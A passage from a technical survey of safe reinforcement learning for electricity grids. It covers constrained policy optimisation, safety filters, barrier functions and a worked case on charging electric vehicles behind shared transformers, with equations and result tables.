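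With a budget of zero, the recovery steps continue until the mean power reaches zero. Lowering the mean power by 1 kW reduces the expected overload by about $p$ kW, where $p$ is the chance of an overload. Under the linear approximation, removing all overload therefore requires a cut equal to the expected overload divided by $p$, which is the average size of an overload when one occurs. This is 2.2 kW at a mean power of 31.0 kW, 1.6 kW at 24.5 kW and still 0.7 kW when the cars get almost nothing. The trust region allows a cut of only 0.28 kW per update, so every update is a recovery step, and the controller takes about 110 of them to go from 31.0 kW to zero.

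This calculation assumes that CPO has the exact expected overload. When CPO estimates it from samples, a batch without any overload gives an estimated excess of zero, and CPO raises the power again. The power drifts around the level at which most batches contain no overload, so the margin depends on the batch size. If the estimated cost comes from a neural network that predicts a little overload even when there is none, the recovery steps continue until the controller does almost nothing. The formula makes this worse because it scales every step to the full size of the trust region. A tiny cost gradient that is mostly noise therefore moves the policy as far as a large one, unless the check in the fourth step shortens the move.

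Several later methods also account for the reward during recovery. *ACPO* (2023) adds the reward gradient back into the recovery step. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses a direction that lowers the cost without lowering the reward or, if there is none, the one that lowers the reward least. It also continues recovery until the cost is some way below the budget, which prevents constant switching between the two modes but leaves part of the budget unused for a while.

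Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, compare the direction that raises reward with the one that lowers risk. If the two conflict, their method removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines what is left. They prove that a small enough step in the combined direction improves both reward and risk if the gradients are exact.

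In tests of the new method, existing methods either broke the safety limit or were more cautious than necessary. The task was emergency braking, in which a simulated car has to stop before an obstacle while minimising a cost based on braking effort and speed. From 15 starting positions, CPO always stopped in time, but its cost averaged 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods failed to stop in time from at least one position. The new method always stopped in time, and its cost was 1% above the optimum.

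In two of the same team's navigation tasks, however, CPO's violation rates were 50% and 47%, about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. A method's reputation for caution or risk is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular grid.

### Errors in the estimated cost

All these methods rely on an estimate of future violations. Many use a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the total future violation from the current state. If the estimate is wrong, training compares the wrong number with the budget. In the running example, an estimate that is 0.05 kW too high leads to 30.5 kW for the cars and a 2.8% chance of overload, while one that is 0.05 kW too low leads to 32.6 kW and a 7.0% chance. If the estimate is too high by more than the budget of 0.104 kW, no policy appears to satisfy the constraint and the multiplier rises without limit, as it would with a budget of zero.

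Rare violations make such errors likely. Hao and colleagues point out that as a policy becomes safer, it generates fewer examples of violations to learn from. If 0.1% of 15-minute steps have an overload and the steps are independent, 38% of ten-day batches contain no overloads. A critic trained on such batches drifts towards predicting zero, and the policy takes riskier actions until the next overload.

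Discounting adds an error that always makes the measured cost too low. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 15-minute steps that start at midnight, an overload at 8 p.m. counts only 45% as much as one at midnight. Many cars arrive in the evening, when household demand is also high, so a discounted cost understates the overloads that matter most. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by comparing the undiscounted cost of each episode with the budget.

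Some earlier Lagrangian methods train one critic on the reward minus the cost times the multiplier. This critic's estimates become outdated whenever the multiplier changes, so Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for the reward and the cost and combine their estimates using the current multiplier.

Grid problems usually have several limits, and a single cost critic adds their costs together. Suppose a feeder has a voltage problem that the chargers cannot fix and a transformer that is well within its limit. A shared multiplier keeps rising because of the voltage, and the controller cuts charging even though charging did not cause the problem. The costs can also arrive at different times. In Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' problem, overload costs arise in the step that causes them, while the cost of undercharged cars arrives only in the last step of the day.

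Using a separate critic and multiplier for each limit is meant to keep one limit from distorting the penalty for violating another. It does not make rare violations easier to predict, because each critic learns from only its own share of the examples. The case on voltage limits below includes a test of this approach.

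## Correcting actions before they reach the grid

A policy trained with penalties or multipliers can still propose an action that causes an overload at any moment, because training only influences how often overloads happen and how large they are on average. A safety filter checks each proposed action while the controller is running and replaces any that would cause a violation. For this reason, Su and colleagues list projections and safety layers as ways to enforce hard limits at every instant, and penalties and multipliers as ways to enforce soft limits on a running total. But a filter has to predict violations, and a wrong prediction can let an overload through or block a harmless action.

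### Propose, predict, accept or replace

A filter repeats three steps in every control interval:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A model of the grid predicts the loading or voltage that this action would cause.
3. If the prediction is within the limits, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it sends a replacement.

The most common replacement is a projection, the closest action that the model judges to be within the limits. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

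$$\hat u=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\;\tfrac12\|\tilde u-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$$

where $u$ is the proposed action, $x$ is the state and $s$ collects the limits. With a single linear limit $a^{\top}\tilde u\le b$, the solution is

$$\hat u=u-\frac{\max(0,\;a^{\top}u-b)}{a^{\top}a}\,a$$

In the running example, suppose the policy proposes 30 kW for one charger and 20 kW for another while the headroom is 40 kW. Here $a=(1,1)$ and $b=40$, and the proposal is 10 kW too high. The projection subtracts 5 kW from each charger, leaving 25 and 15 kW. Scaling both down by the same factor, 0.8, would leave 24 and 16 kW. Both corrections use the whole headroom. If the proposal is 47 and 3 kW, the projection gives 40 kW to the first charger and nothing to the second, while scaling leaves the second charger 2.4 kW. The vehicle-charging case below includes a test of a headroom projection.

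Some actions have no useful closest alternative. For line switching, Malik simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would push a line over its limit (see the transmission case below).

### A linear grid model as a safety layer

Predicting a transformer's load takes one addition, but predicting voltages takes a model of the network. The exact power-flow equations are nonlinear, so many filters use a linear approximation called linearised DistFlow. For a network that branches out from a substation without loops, it gives the voltage at node $i$ as

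$$v_i^2\approx v_0^2-2\sum_j\big(R_{ij}\,p_j+X_{ij}\,q_j\big)$$

Here $v_0$ is the substation's voltage, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the active and reactive power drawn at node $j$. The wires shared by the paths to $i$ and $j$ have resistance $R_{ij}$ and reactance $X_{ij}$. The approximation leaves out losses in the wires, so it slightly overestimates the voltage when demand is heavy.

Suppose the transformer is large enough, but the voltage at the end of the street may fall by only another 1.2% of nominal. Each kW drawn by the near charger lowers that voltage by 0.02%, and each kW drawn by the far one lowers it by 0.04%. The proposed 30 kW for the near charger and 20 kW for the far one would lower it by 1.4%. The projection cuts the near charger by 2 kW and the far one by 4 kW, which leaves 44 kW in total. Cutting only the far charger, by 5 kW, would also meet the limit and leave 45 kW. The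 safe action closest to the proposal therefore doesn't always deliver the most energy.

In *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025) put such a layer on top of TD3, an improved version of the DDPG algorithm. Their simulated network has 18 nodes, each with up to 50 kW of flexible power from batteries, cars and other devices. The controller must keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal while using as little of this flexible power as possible. The table shows averages for 30 days not used in training, with the cost measured against an optimum computed with perfect forecasts.

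| Controller | Cost error | Voltage violations | Computing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with DistFlow layer | 11.6% | 0 | 29 s |
| TD3 with penalty | 35.9% | 14 | 16 s |
| DDPG with penalty | 37.2% | 15 | 16 s |
| DDPG with learned linear layer | 67.1% | 19 | 25 s |

The DistFlow layer eliminated violations and reduced the cost. The learned layer uses random trial data to estimate how actions affect voltage, and DDPG did worse with it than without it. Hou and colleagues explain that the layer often pushed actions in the wrong direction, which also spoiled the data for further training. A filter with a bad model can therefore cause both failures at once.

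The layer subtracts a margin from the voltage limits to cover the linearisation error. A margin of 0.001 led to violations in training. With 0.002 there were none, and raising it to 0.005 worsened performance by about 5%. Hou and colleagues compared a year of linearised voltages with exact ones on networks of 18 to 124 nodes and found errors of up to 0.0019 of the nominal voltage, which they take as support for 0.002. However, their formulas apply the margin to the squared voltage, so a margin of 0.002 covers an error of only about 0.001 in the voltage itself. An engineer who copies the method should measure the error and set the margin in the same units.

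The filter and the simulator in this test used the same wire data, so linearisation was the only model error. Utilities' records of local networks are often less accurate. *SAVER* (2021), an earlier safety layer for voltage, also assumes that resistances and reactances are known, and it leaves adding a margin for errors in them to future work.

### Limits on quantities that change slowly

Temperature, frequency and stored energy depend on past actions as well as the current one. By the time such a quantity reaches its limit, it may be too late to stop it. A control barrier function restricts how fast the quantity may approach the limit. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter accepts only actions for which

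$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The permitted speed shrinks to zero at the edge.

Suppose the transformer's hottest spot may not exceed 120 °C, so that $h=120-\theta$. Suppose also that its temperature moves towards a final value $\theta_\infty$, set by the load, with a time constant $T$ of three hours. The condition then becomes

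$$\theta_\infty\le\theta+\gamma T\,(120-\theta)$$

The value of $\gamma$ determines how much of the transformer's thermal headroom the controller can use. If the transformer is at 110 °C and $\gamma$ is 1 per hour, the filter allows a load that would eventually heat it to 140 °C, because the filter can reduce the load before the transformer gets that hot. With $\gamma=1/3$, the permitted final temperature is 120 °C, the same as under a static limit. With $\gamma=1/6$, it is 115 °C, which is stricter than the static limit.

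The function also has to be valid, which means that every state in the safe set must have an available action that satisfies the condition. If the houses alone would heat the transformer to 130 °C this evening, switching off the chargers at 119 °C would not keep it below 120 °C. The real safe set is then smaller, and the filter has to keep the transformer cooler beforehand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main difficulty with this method as finding a valid function when actions are limited.

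*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) applies barrier functions to the frequency and voltage of generators. Commands pass through a chain of devices before they have an effect, so in one test network the command first appears in the fourth derivative of the voltage barrier. The filter also needs bounds on how fast loads can change, and assumes the worst disturbance within them.

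### Safe sets computed backwards

Another approach is to compute the safe set explicitly by working backward in time. Suppose the houses in the running example will draw 110 kW from 6 to 8 p.m., and a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 15 kW has to cover the excess. Ignoring losses, the battery needs 20 kWh at 6 p.m. If the transformer can spare 15 kW in the hour before, the battery needs at least 5 kWh at 5 p.m. A filter that checks only one step ahead would let the battery run empty at 5:45 p.m., since nothing is overloaded yet, and would have no safe action left at 6 p.m.

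Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, used this kind of calculation for a house with solar panels and two batteries. The house always had to be able to run for an hour without the grid. The filter works backwards through 60 one-minute steps to find the set of battery charges that are sufficient under the worst forecast, then projects the proposed action so that the next charge stays in that set.

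Eichelbeck and colleagues compared this controller with a baseline whose filter enforced only the basic battery and power limits. The baseline received a penalty in training whenever its reserve was too small. They also tested the first controller with the islanding check removed after training.

| Controller, over 50 simulated days | Average daily cost | Largest shortfall in reserve |
|---|---|---|
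| Trained and run with the islanding check | 122.69 | 0 kWh (within solver tolerance) |
| Trained with the check, run without it | 121.39 | 0.40 kWh |
| Baseline | 114.34 | 0.67 kWh |

The safe controller cost 7% more than the baseline, but removing the filter after training saved only 1%. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the learned policy. Some of it is unavoidable, because energy held in reserve cannot be used to save money at other times. The controller may also have learned to hold more energy in reserve than it needed, because training penalized it for every correction by the filter. These two causes cannot be separated without an optimal schedule for the same reserve requirement to compare against. The forecast errors were simulated within known bounds, which made the worst case easier to specify than it would be in practice.

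A set for permanent operation has to work without an end time. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, use a robust controlled-invariant set $S$. From any state in $S$, some action keeps the next state in $S$ under every disturbance in a bounded set $D$. The safe actions in state $x$ are

$$\Omega(x)=\{u\in U:\;x^{+}\in S\ \text{ for all } d\in D\}$$

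where $U$ contains the actions the equipment can carry out and $x^{+}$ is the next state. Instead of projecting, Tabas and Zhang stretch or shrink the neural network's output to fit $\Omega(x)$. The network outputs a point in a square box, and a formula maps the centre of the box to a known safe action and its edge to the edge of the safe set. In the two-charger example, take 10 kW for each charger as the centre. An output of (1, 0.5), on the edge of the box, becomes 23.3 and 16.7 kW, which uses the full 40 kW. An output of (0.5, 0.25) becomes 16.7 and 13.3 kW. This takes no optimisation at run time, and every output leads to a different safe action.

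Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a simulated network with three generators, three controllable inverters and three varying loads. The generators' angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal values. The learned controller cost less to run than the linear controller used to compute the safe set, and it never exceeded the limit. A controller trained with a penalty exceeded the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then exceeded it again in testing.

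### Putting the limits inside the optimisation

A projection selects the action closest to the proposed one, regardless of its cost. Embedded optimisation instead searches for the best action within the limits. Hou, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems*, train a policy and a critic in the usual way, with a penalty for voltage violations. They then discard the policy and keep the critic, which estimates the future reward of each action. Each unit in the critic's neural network outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so a mixed-integer program can represent the network exactly with one on/off variable per unit. A solver can then find the action with the highest estimated reward that satisfies the voltage and battery limits.

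On a 34-node feeder with five batteries, the three versions of this method had no voltage violations in 30 unseen days, and their costs were 10.4% to 19.3% above an optimum with perfect forecasts. Two ordinary learned policies had 33 and 45 violations and costs 28.5% and 34.3% above the optimum. Hou and colleagues attribute the lower costs to the solver, which finds the critic's best action exactly, while the ordinary policies only approximate it. Testing the solver without voltage limits would have shown how much the limits raised costs. Computing a day's 96 decisions took 43 to 57 seconds instead of 16, still fast enough for 15-minute steps.

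*Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds the power-flow equations into the policy. The neural network chooses the generators' output and some of the voltages. Newton's method, a standard equation solver, then computes the remaining voltages so that supply and demand balance at every node. A further correction handles the other limits. A second layer divides each charging station's power among its cars.

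The second layer has to make sure that every car is ready at departure. It does so by setting a minimum for the energy that each car must receive in the current hour:

$$P_{\min}(t)=\max\big(0,\;E_{\text{needed}}-n\,P_{\text{phys}}\big)$$

Here $E_{\text{needed}}$ is the charge still missing, $n$ is the number of hours left after this one and $P_{\text{phys}}$ is the most the car can take in an hour. In the tests, each car stayed eight hours and had to go from 20% to 80% charge at up to 20 percentage points an hour. Ignoring losses, it could wait for five hours but then had to charge at full power for three. The minimum guarantees each car enough time to charge, but if many cars wait until their last three hours, their combined minimum can exceed the headroom.

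Yan and colleagues compared the method with model predictive control on three test networks.

| Network | Cost above model predictive control | Runtime, learned | Runtime, model predictive control | Largest power-balance error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 10% | 1.0 s | 309 s | 0.0020 |
| 30 buses | 13% | 0.9 s | 473 s | 0.0002 |
| 141 buses | 7% | 5.0 s | 5,173 s | 0.4138 |

Every car received its required charge under both methods, compared with only 66% to 92% of cars under four other safe learning methods. Yan and colleagues report speed-ups of 52, 67 and 319 times, but their listed runtimes imply about 300, 540 and 1,040 times. The learned schedules left a much larger power-balance error on the largest network than on the other two, so the 7% cost gap there is not between two fully feasible schedules. The speed-up may also matter little in practice, because the schedule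 has hourly steps and, if 5,173 seconds is the time for all 24 of them, model predictive control needs less than four minutes per step.

### Where filters leave capacity unused

Filters often use a simplified safe set that lies inside the real one. Markgraf and colleagues note that designers prefer convex shapes such as polytopes and ellipsoids, which are easy to compute with and always have a single point closest to the proposed action. In the running example, a designer might replace the shared limit of 40 kW with a separate limit of 20 kW per charger. The chargers can then never overload the transformer, but a car charging alone gets only half of the available power.

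Planning for worst-case disturbances shrinks the set further. Tabas and Zhang base their disturbance range on the full capacity of the uncontrolled loads and generators, treat the error of their linear model as another disturbance, and use a linear controller to compute the set. Each choice protects the guarantee but may exclude actions that would have been safe. In the battery example, preparing for 115 kW of household load instead of 110 kW raises the charge required at 6 p.m. from 20 to 30 kWh.

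A crude replacement action can waste even more. Suppose the filter has a meter on the transformer but the policy does not, so the policy has to rely on the headroom's average of 40 kW and standard deviation of 5 kW. If the filter trims excessive requests to the headroom, the policy can always request the maximum, and the cars get 40 kW on average. If the filter instead switches the chargers off whenever a request exceeds the headroom, the policy's best request is 32.8 kW, and the cars get only 30.3 kW on average. That is a quarter less energy, although both filters prevent all overloads.

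### Where violations still get through

A filter's guarantee applies to its model of the grid. If the modelled headroom is 45 kW but the real headroom is 40 kW, the filter will allow a 5 kW overload. Old measurements can cause the same error, for example when household load is rising by 0.5 kW a minute and the last reading is ten minutes old. Albustami and colleagues prove that the violation that can build up between two control updates is at most proportional to the time between them. Their guarantee covers only periods in which no device switches or reaches a built-in limit, and faults often cause both.

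Sometimes no safe action exists, for instance when the houses alone draw more than 100 kW. Software that insists on meeting the limit may then return no action at all. Many filters therefore include a slack variable $\xi$, which permits a violation at a price:

$$\min_{\tilde u,\;\xi\ge0}\;\|\tilde u-u\|^2+\kappa\,\xi^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{\top}\tilde u\le b+\xi$$

With the slack, the filter always returns an answer, but it may use the slack even when a safe action exists. For the proposal of 30 and 20 kW, a penalty weight $\kappa$ of 10 gives the first charger 25.2 kW and the second 15.2 kW, which overloads the transformer by 0.48 kW. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, the overload is 0.005 kW. The penalty weight therefore needs to be high. Operators should also log the slack, since repeated use is a sign that the limit or the model is wrong.

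Switching everything off is not always a safe fallback either. On a sunny afternoon, car chargers may be absorbing solar power that would otherwise push the street's voltage above its upper limit.

### A perfect filter and its long-run cost

Many researchers have assumed that filtering must reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an ideal filter does not. Their problem requires that the system never fail, with probability 1. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions in state $s$ after which the next state is certain to lie in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies

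$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

This filter replaces every unsafe action and no safe one, so it is also called least-restrictive. Suppose training with the filter produces a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered system. By the theorem, this policy, run through the same filter, also has an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

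The filter passes on every action of a safe policy unchanged, so a filtered controller can do anything a safe policy can. It can't do better than the best safe policy, because filtering makes it a safe policy too. The replacement for an unsafe action doesn't have to be good, since a policy that observes the full state can learn to propose the best safe action itself. The crude fallback in the previous example hurt performance because the policy could not observe the headroom.

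Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot car that had to avoid walls and obstacles, using five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. It allowed no violations in training. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of the two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter performed at least as well as the unfiltered methods.

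### The assumptions on a real grid

The theorem compares the filtered controller with the best policy that never fails, which may be very cautious. In the running example with only a forecast, the normal distribution sets no lower limit on headroom, so no charging power is certain to be safe. A perfect filter would keep the chargers off, and by the theorem's standard this would be optimal. The capacity goes unused because the filter requires certainty, and an operator who accepts a small violation budget could deliver more.

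The theorem also assumes that the largest safe set is known. This is realistic for one transformer with a meter and a fixed limit, where the safe charging powers can be found by subtraction. Finding the set is much harder for a feeder with many batteries, temperatures and voltages. Oh and colleagues write that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, so they used neural approximations in their tests. With a smaller valid set, the controller remains safe but can only become optimal within that set, while a set that is too large allows violations again.

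The guarantee holds only if every training run and later operation start in a safe state. But a grid controller may have to take over after a fault or a power cut, when all the heat pumps on a street restart together and the transformer is already overloaded. Albustami and colleagues treat such situations as recovery problems outside their guarantee, so a grid operator would need a separate procedure to bring the system back within its limits.

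The dynamics must not change over time. Daily and seasonal patterns meet this condition if the state includes the time and date, and the state can also include a weather-dependent rating. New heat pumps, a replaced cable or a switch that connects the street to another feeder change the dynamics, so the engineer would have to recompute the safe set and possibly retrain the policy. Finally, the theorem guarantees the best result only if training converges to it, which deep learning methods generally cannot ensure.

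### Training with the filter in place

A team can add the filter after training or train with it from the start. If the filter is added afterward, the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such conflicts made the controller oscillate. Training with the filter prevents violations while the policy is still poor and lets the policy learn what happens after a correction. In one of their two tasks, it also made learning much faster, probably because the policy spent less time on unsafe actions.

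But projection removes some of the information that the policy learns from. In the two-charger example, requests of 30 and 20 kW, 35 and 25 kW, and 50 and 40 kW all become 25 and 15 kW. They earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell that the last request was much further over the limit. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It affects training differently depending on whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the critic has to discover from data that the reward no longer changes. In the second, training differentiates through the projection, whose derivative here is

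$$\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial u}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both requests by 1 kW changes nothing, so the policy gets no signal to reduce its total request. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. After they added remedies to both versions, the one with the filter in the policy matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

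The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, $w\|u-\hat u\|^2$. This pushes the policy's requests back towards the safe set, but it can also make the policy too cautious. Consider again the policy that does not observe the headroom, paired with a filter that does. Without a penalty, it requests the maximum and delivers 40 kW on average. If each delivered kW is worth 1 point and $w$ is 0.125 points per squared kW, its best request is 40 kW. The cars then get 38 kW on average, because the policy stops using the extra headroom in hours when there is more than expected. Giving the policy the same meter reading as the filter would avoid this loss.

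The stored training data should contain the action the grid received. Hou and colleagues' DistFlow controller records the corrected action with the resulting reward, so its critic does not attribute that reward to the unsafe action the policy proposed. They note that this works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

A controller trained with a filter still needs the filter after training, because the controller has little experience of the states that the filter kept it out of. In the islanding study, the controller trained with the full filter fell 0.40 kWh short of the required reserve when the islanding check was turned off. If the filter could fail in operation, for instance because a meter stops reporting, the controller also needs a tested fallback.

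## Worked case: charging electric vehicles behind shared transformers

At a transformer with a meter and a known limit, a projection can stop overloads without any learning. The case for a learned charging controller therefore depends on how well it uses the capacity within the limit. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested transformer-constrained charging policy learning (TC-CPL) at two simulated sites, and it nearly eliminated overload at both. At one site it clearly outperformed the rule it was meant to replace, but at the other the same rule with a projection followed the purchased power more closely than TC-CPL did.

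### The task and the two sites

The operator has to follow a power profile purchased a day ahead and divided into quarter-hour steps. The existing round-robin rule divides the purchased power by the rating of a charging port to get the number of cars to charge at once, then rotates through the cars. It does not take the transformers into account.

The larger site is a Dutch city district with 600 ports, about 1,000 charging sessions a day and 122 transformers with limits from 95 to 760 kW. The smaller site has 20 ports, 6 to 21 sessions a day and a single 42 kW transformer, which also supplies households with solar panels. At both sites, the limits drop for part of each day during a demand-response event, when the grid operator asks for less load. The limit at the smaller site falls to between 20 and 38 kW during these events. Both sites run in the open simulator described in *EV2Gym* (2024),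 with arrivals and departures drawn from records of Dutch public chargers.

TC-CPL observes the time, the purchased power, the power delivered in the last interval and the maximum power the connected cars could draw. For each transformer, it observes the current limit, the lowest limit announced for the coming intervals, and the household load minus solar output. For each port, it observes whether a car is accepting power, how long the car has been there and how much energy it has received. The observations do not include when a car will leave, how full its battery is or how much energy the driver needs. However, the simulator indirectly reveals departures 15 minutes ahead, because it excludes cars in their last interval when it calculates the maximum power.

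The round-robin rule is only a starting point, because the policy's corrections can cancel a command or raise it from zero to full power.

### Margins and self-tuned prices

Training uses stricter limits than the final test. The overload cost counts power above

$$\tilde P=\max(0.95\,\bar P,\;P_{\text{other}})$$

where $\bar P$ is the transformer's limit and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the load that the controller does not command. The 5% back-off takes 2.1 kW off the 42 kW limit. The maximum leaves out any overload that the houses cause alone. Mean driver satisfaction, the departure-charge score introduced earlier, must reach 0.98 in training and 0.95 in the test.

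The back-off also compensates for a flaw in the simulator, which adds the power entering the batteries to the transformer's load but omits charging losses. These losses are at most 5%, so a controller that stays within the tightened limit would also stay within the real one with losses included.

The Lagrange multiplier, or price, for each constraint follows the proportional-integral rule described earlier. After a group of training days with an average violation of $v_n$, the program sets

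$$\Xi_n=\Xi_{n-1}+2\,v_n,\qquad \lambda_n=5\,v_n+\Xi_n$$

with both quantities held between 0 and 500. The overload price starts at 10. If the first group of days averages 3 kWh of overload a day, the running total $\Xi$ rises to 16 and the price to 31. If the next group has no overload, the price falls back to 16.

The service price uses the same formula but changes far more slowly because satisfaction is a fraction. A mean satisfaction of 0.95, which is 0.03 below the target, adds only 0.06 to the running total.

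The team trained TC-CPL five times per site, each time for a million steps (about 10,400 simulated days). They then tested every controller on the same 100 days.

### Results in the district

| Controller | Delivered energy (kWh/day) | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with overload | Tracking error (kWh/day) | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power on arrival | 11,919 | 3.98 | 76% | 5,727 | 0.997 |
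| Round-robin | 9,891 | 3.59 | 77% | 3,411 | 0.959 |
| CPO | 1,269 | 0.0041 | 3.4% | 12,036 | 0.686 |
| TC-CPL | 11,510 | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 2,494 | 0.989 |
| Offline optimum | 11,740 | 0 | 0% | 1,562 | 0.994 |

TC-CPL delivered 16% more energy than round-robin and followed the profile 27% more closely. Over 500 test days (100 for each training run), it overloaded transformers in only two quarter-hours, both in the same run, and the worst overload was 3.2 kW, or 1.35% above the limit. The share of cars that left with less than 80% of the expected charge fell from 6.2% to 1.8%. DDPG and PPO, two ordinary learners with no term for overload or service, did worse than round-robin on both energy and tracking and still overloaded transformers on more than half of the days.

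The overload that TC-CPL removed was already small. Round-robin exceeded a limit in 200 of about 1.2 million transformer-intervals, and its overload was 0.04% of the energy it delivered. The worst case was serious, at 34 kW over the limit, but a projection could have prevented it with little reduction in the energy delivered. Charging every car at full power on arrival also caused only about 4 kWh of overload a day, so with a projection that rule would probably have served drivers better than TC-CPL. The district is difficult because of the purchased profile, which the full-power rule ignores.

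Round-robin's entire tracking error, 3,411 kWh a day, is energy that the operator bought and the cars did not take. The offline optimum never charges above the profile, because that would only add to its error, so its delivered energy and tracking error add up to the purchased energy, 13,302 kWh a day. Round-robin's figures have the same sum, so it never exceeds the profile either. It probably falls short because it counts each selected car as drawing the port's full rating, although many cars draw less. A rule that kept adding cars until it reached the profile would have been a stronger baseline, but the study did not include one.

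CPO, the trust-region method described earlier, almost eliminated overload by delivering 11% of what the optimum delivered. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues caution against blaming the method. They gave CPO the tracking reward and an overload budget of zero, but no term for service, and in each district run all 123 of its updates were recovery steps. The earlier calculation for a budget of zero predicts this drift towards inaction. In the vehicle-to-grid tests by Yan and colleagues, by contrast, CPO often earned high rewards while severely violating limits.

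CPO's satisfaction score of 0.686 also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts the charge a car already had on arrival. A car that arrives and leaves 60% full scores 0.6, so a controller that hardly charges any cars can still score about two-thirds. Under CPO, 94% of cars left with less than 95% of the expected charge.

The improvement in the district did not come from self-tuning. The team also trained a version with fixed penalty weights of 100 for overload and 50 for service, set by hand and never tuned. It delivered 11,514 kWh with 0.0019 kWh of overload, statistically the same result as the self-tuned version. The limit was attainable, and any sufficiently high weight seems to have been enough.

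### The price of caution at a single transformer

The small site is more tightly constrained. Round-robin overloads its transformer on 49% of days, by up to 46% of the limit. At this site, the team varied the two prices in training runs a fifth of the usual length, with two or three runs per setting. The table shows the results with the service price held at 50.

| Overload price | Delivered energy (kWh/day) | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with overload |
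|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118.3 | 1.051 | 27% |
| 100 | 109.6 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 500 | 101.1 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 92.1 | 0.000 | 0.5% |

Raising the overload penalty from 10 to 100 reduced charging by 8.7 kWh a day and removed practically all overload. Raising it further to 2,000 reduced charging by another 17.5 kWh a day without preventing any more overload. The controller trained with a penalty of 2,000 is over-conservative in the strict sense, because another controller with the same information delivered 19% more energy within the same limit.

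The service price matters too. With prices of 10 and 5, the starting values of the self-tuned version, the controller delivered 119.9 kWh with 0.011 kWh of overload. Both results are better than with prices of 10 and 50, although with two training runs each, one bad run could explain the difference in overload. The controller with prices of 10 and 5 also delivered more than the self-tuned version trained for the same time (114.7 kWh), with no statistically clear difference in overload. Self-tuning therefore saves the operator a search for good prices but does not necessarily find the best ones.

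The controllers in these figures are cautious partly because their training stopped early. With full-length training, the controller with fixed penalties of 100 and 50 delivered 116.9 kWh instead of 109.6 kWh, and the self-tuned one delivered 122.4 kWh with 0.0014 kWh of overload. An operator who finds a new controller too cautious should check whether it has finished learning before lowering the penalty.

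Allowing more overload did not consistently increase the energy delivered. With a tolerance of 0.5 kWh a day above the tightened limit, the self-tuned controller delivered 120.8 kWh, and overload rose from 0.003 to 0.032 kWh. With a tolerance of 2 kWh, it delivered only 102.7 kWh, and overload stayed at 0.003 kWh. A larger tolerance should never make the best policy worse, so the drop in delivery must come from training. A positive tolerance lets the running total fall, and the penalty weight on overload then cycled down to zero instead of settling. Training may have stopped at a cautious point in the cycle.

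Removing the 5% back-off raised delivered energy from 114.7 to 119.2 kWh. Overload rose from 0.003 to 0.015 kWh a day, but this difference could be due to chance in these runs. Both figures are far below round-robin's 1.86 kWh, so the back-off accounted for little of the reduction in overload. This is consistent with the controller having an exact reading of the household load, which leaves no forecast error for the back-off to cover. A real site would still need a back-off to allow for charging losses and measurement errors.

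Removing the readings of the transformer's limit and household load worsened the results much more than any change of margin. Without these readings, the controller delivered 59.0 kWh a day, about half as much as with them, and its overload rose from 0.003 to 0.040 kWh. It became both more cautious and less safe, as one would expect when a controller has to guess the headroom.

### Round-robin with a projection

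The strongest evidence against using learning also comes from the small site. The team added a projection that scales down all charging commands behind the transformer whenever their sum exceeds the headroom.

| Controller | Delivered energy (kWh/day) | Overload (kWh/day) | Tracking error (kWh/day) | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 122.7 | 1.86 | 100.0 | 0.974 |
| Round-robin with projection | 120.4 | 0 | 102.3 | 0.971 |
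| TC-CPL | 122.4 | 0.0014 | 122.2 | 0.985 |
| Offline optimum | 128.5 | 0 | 94.2 | 0.994 |

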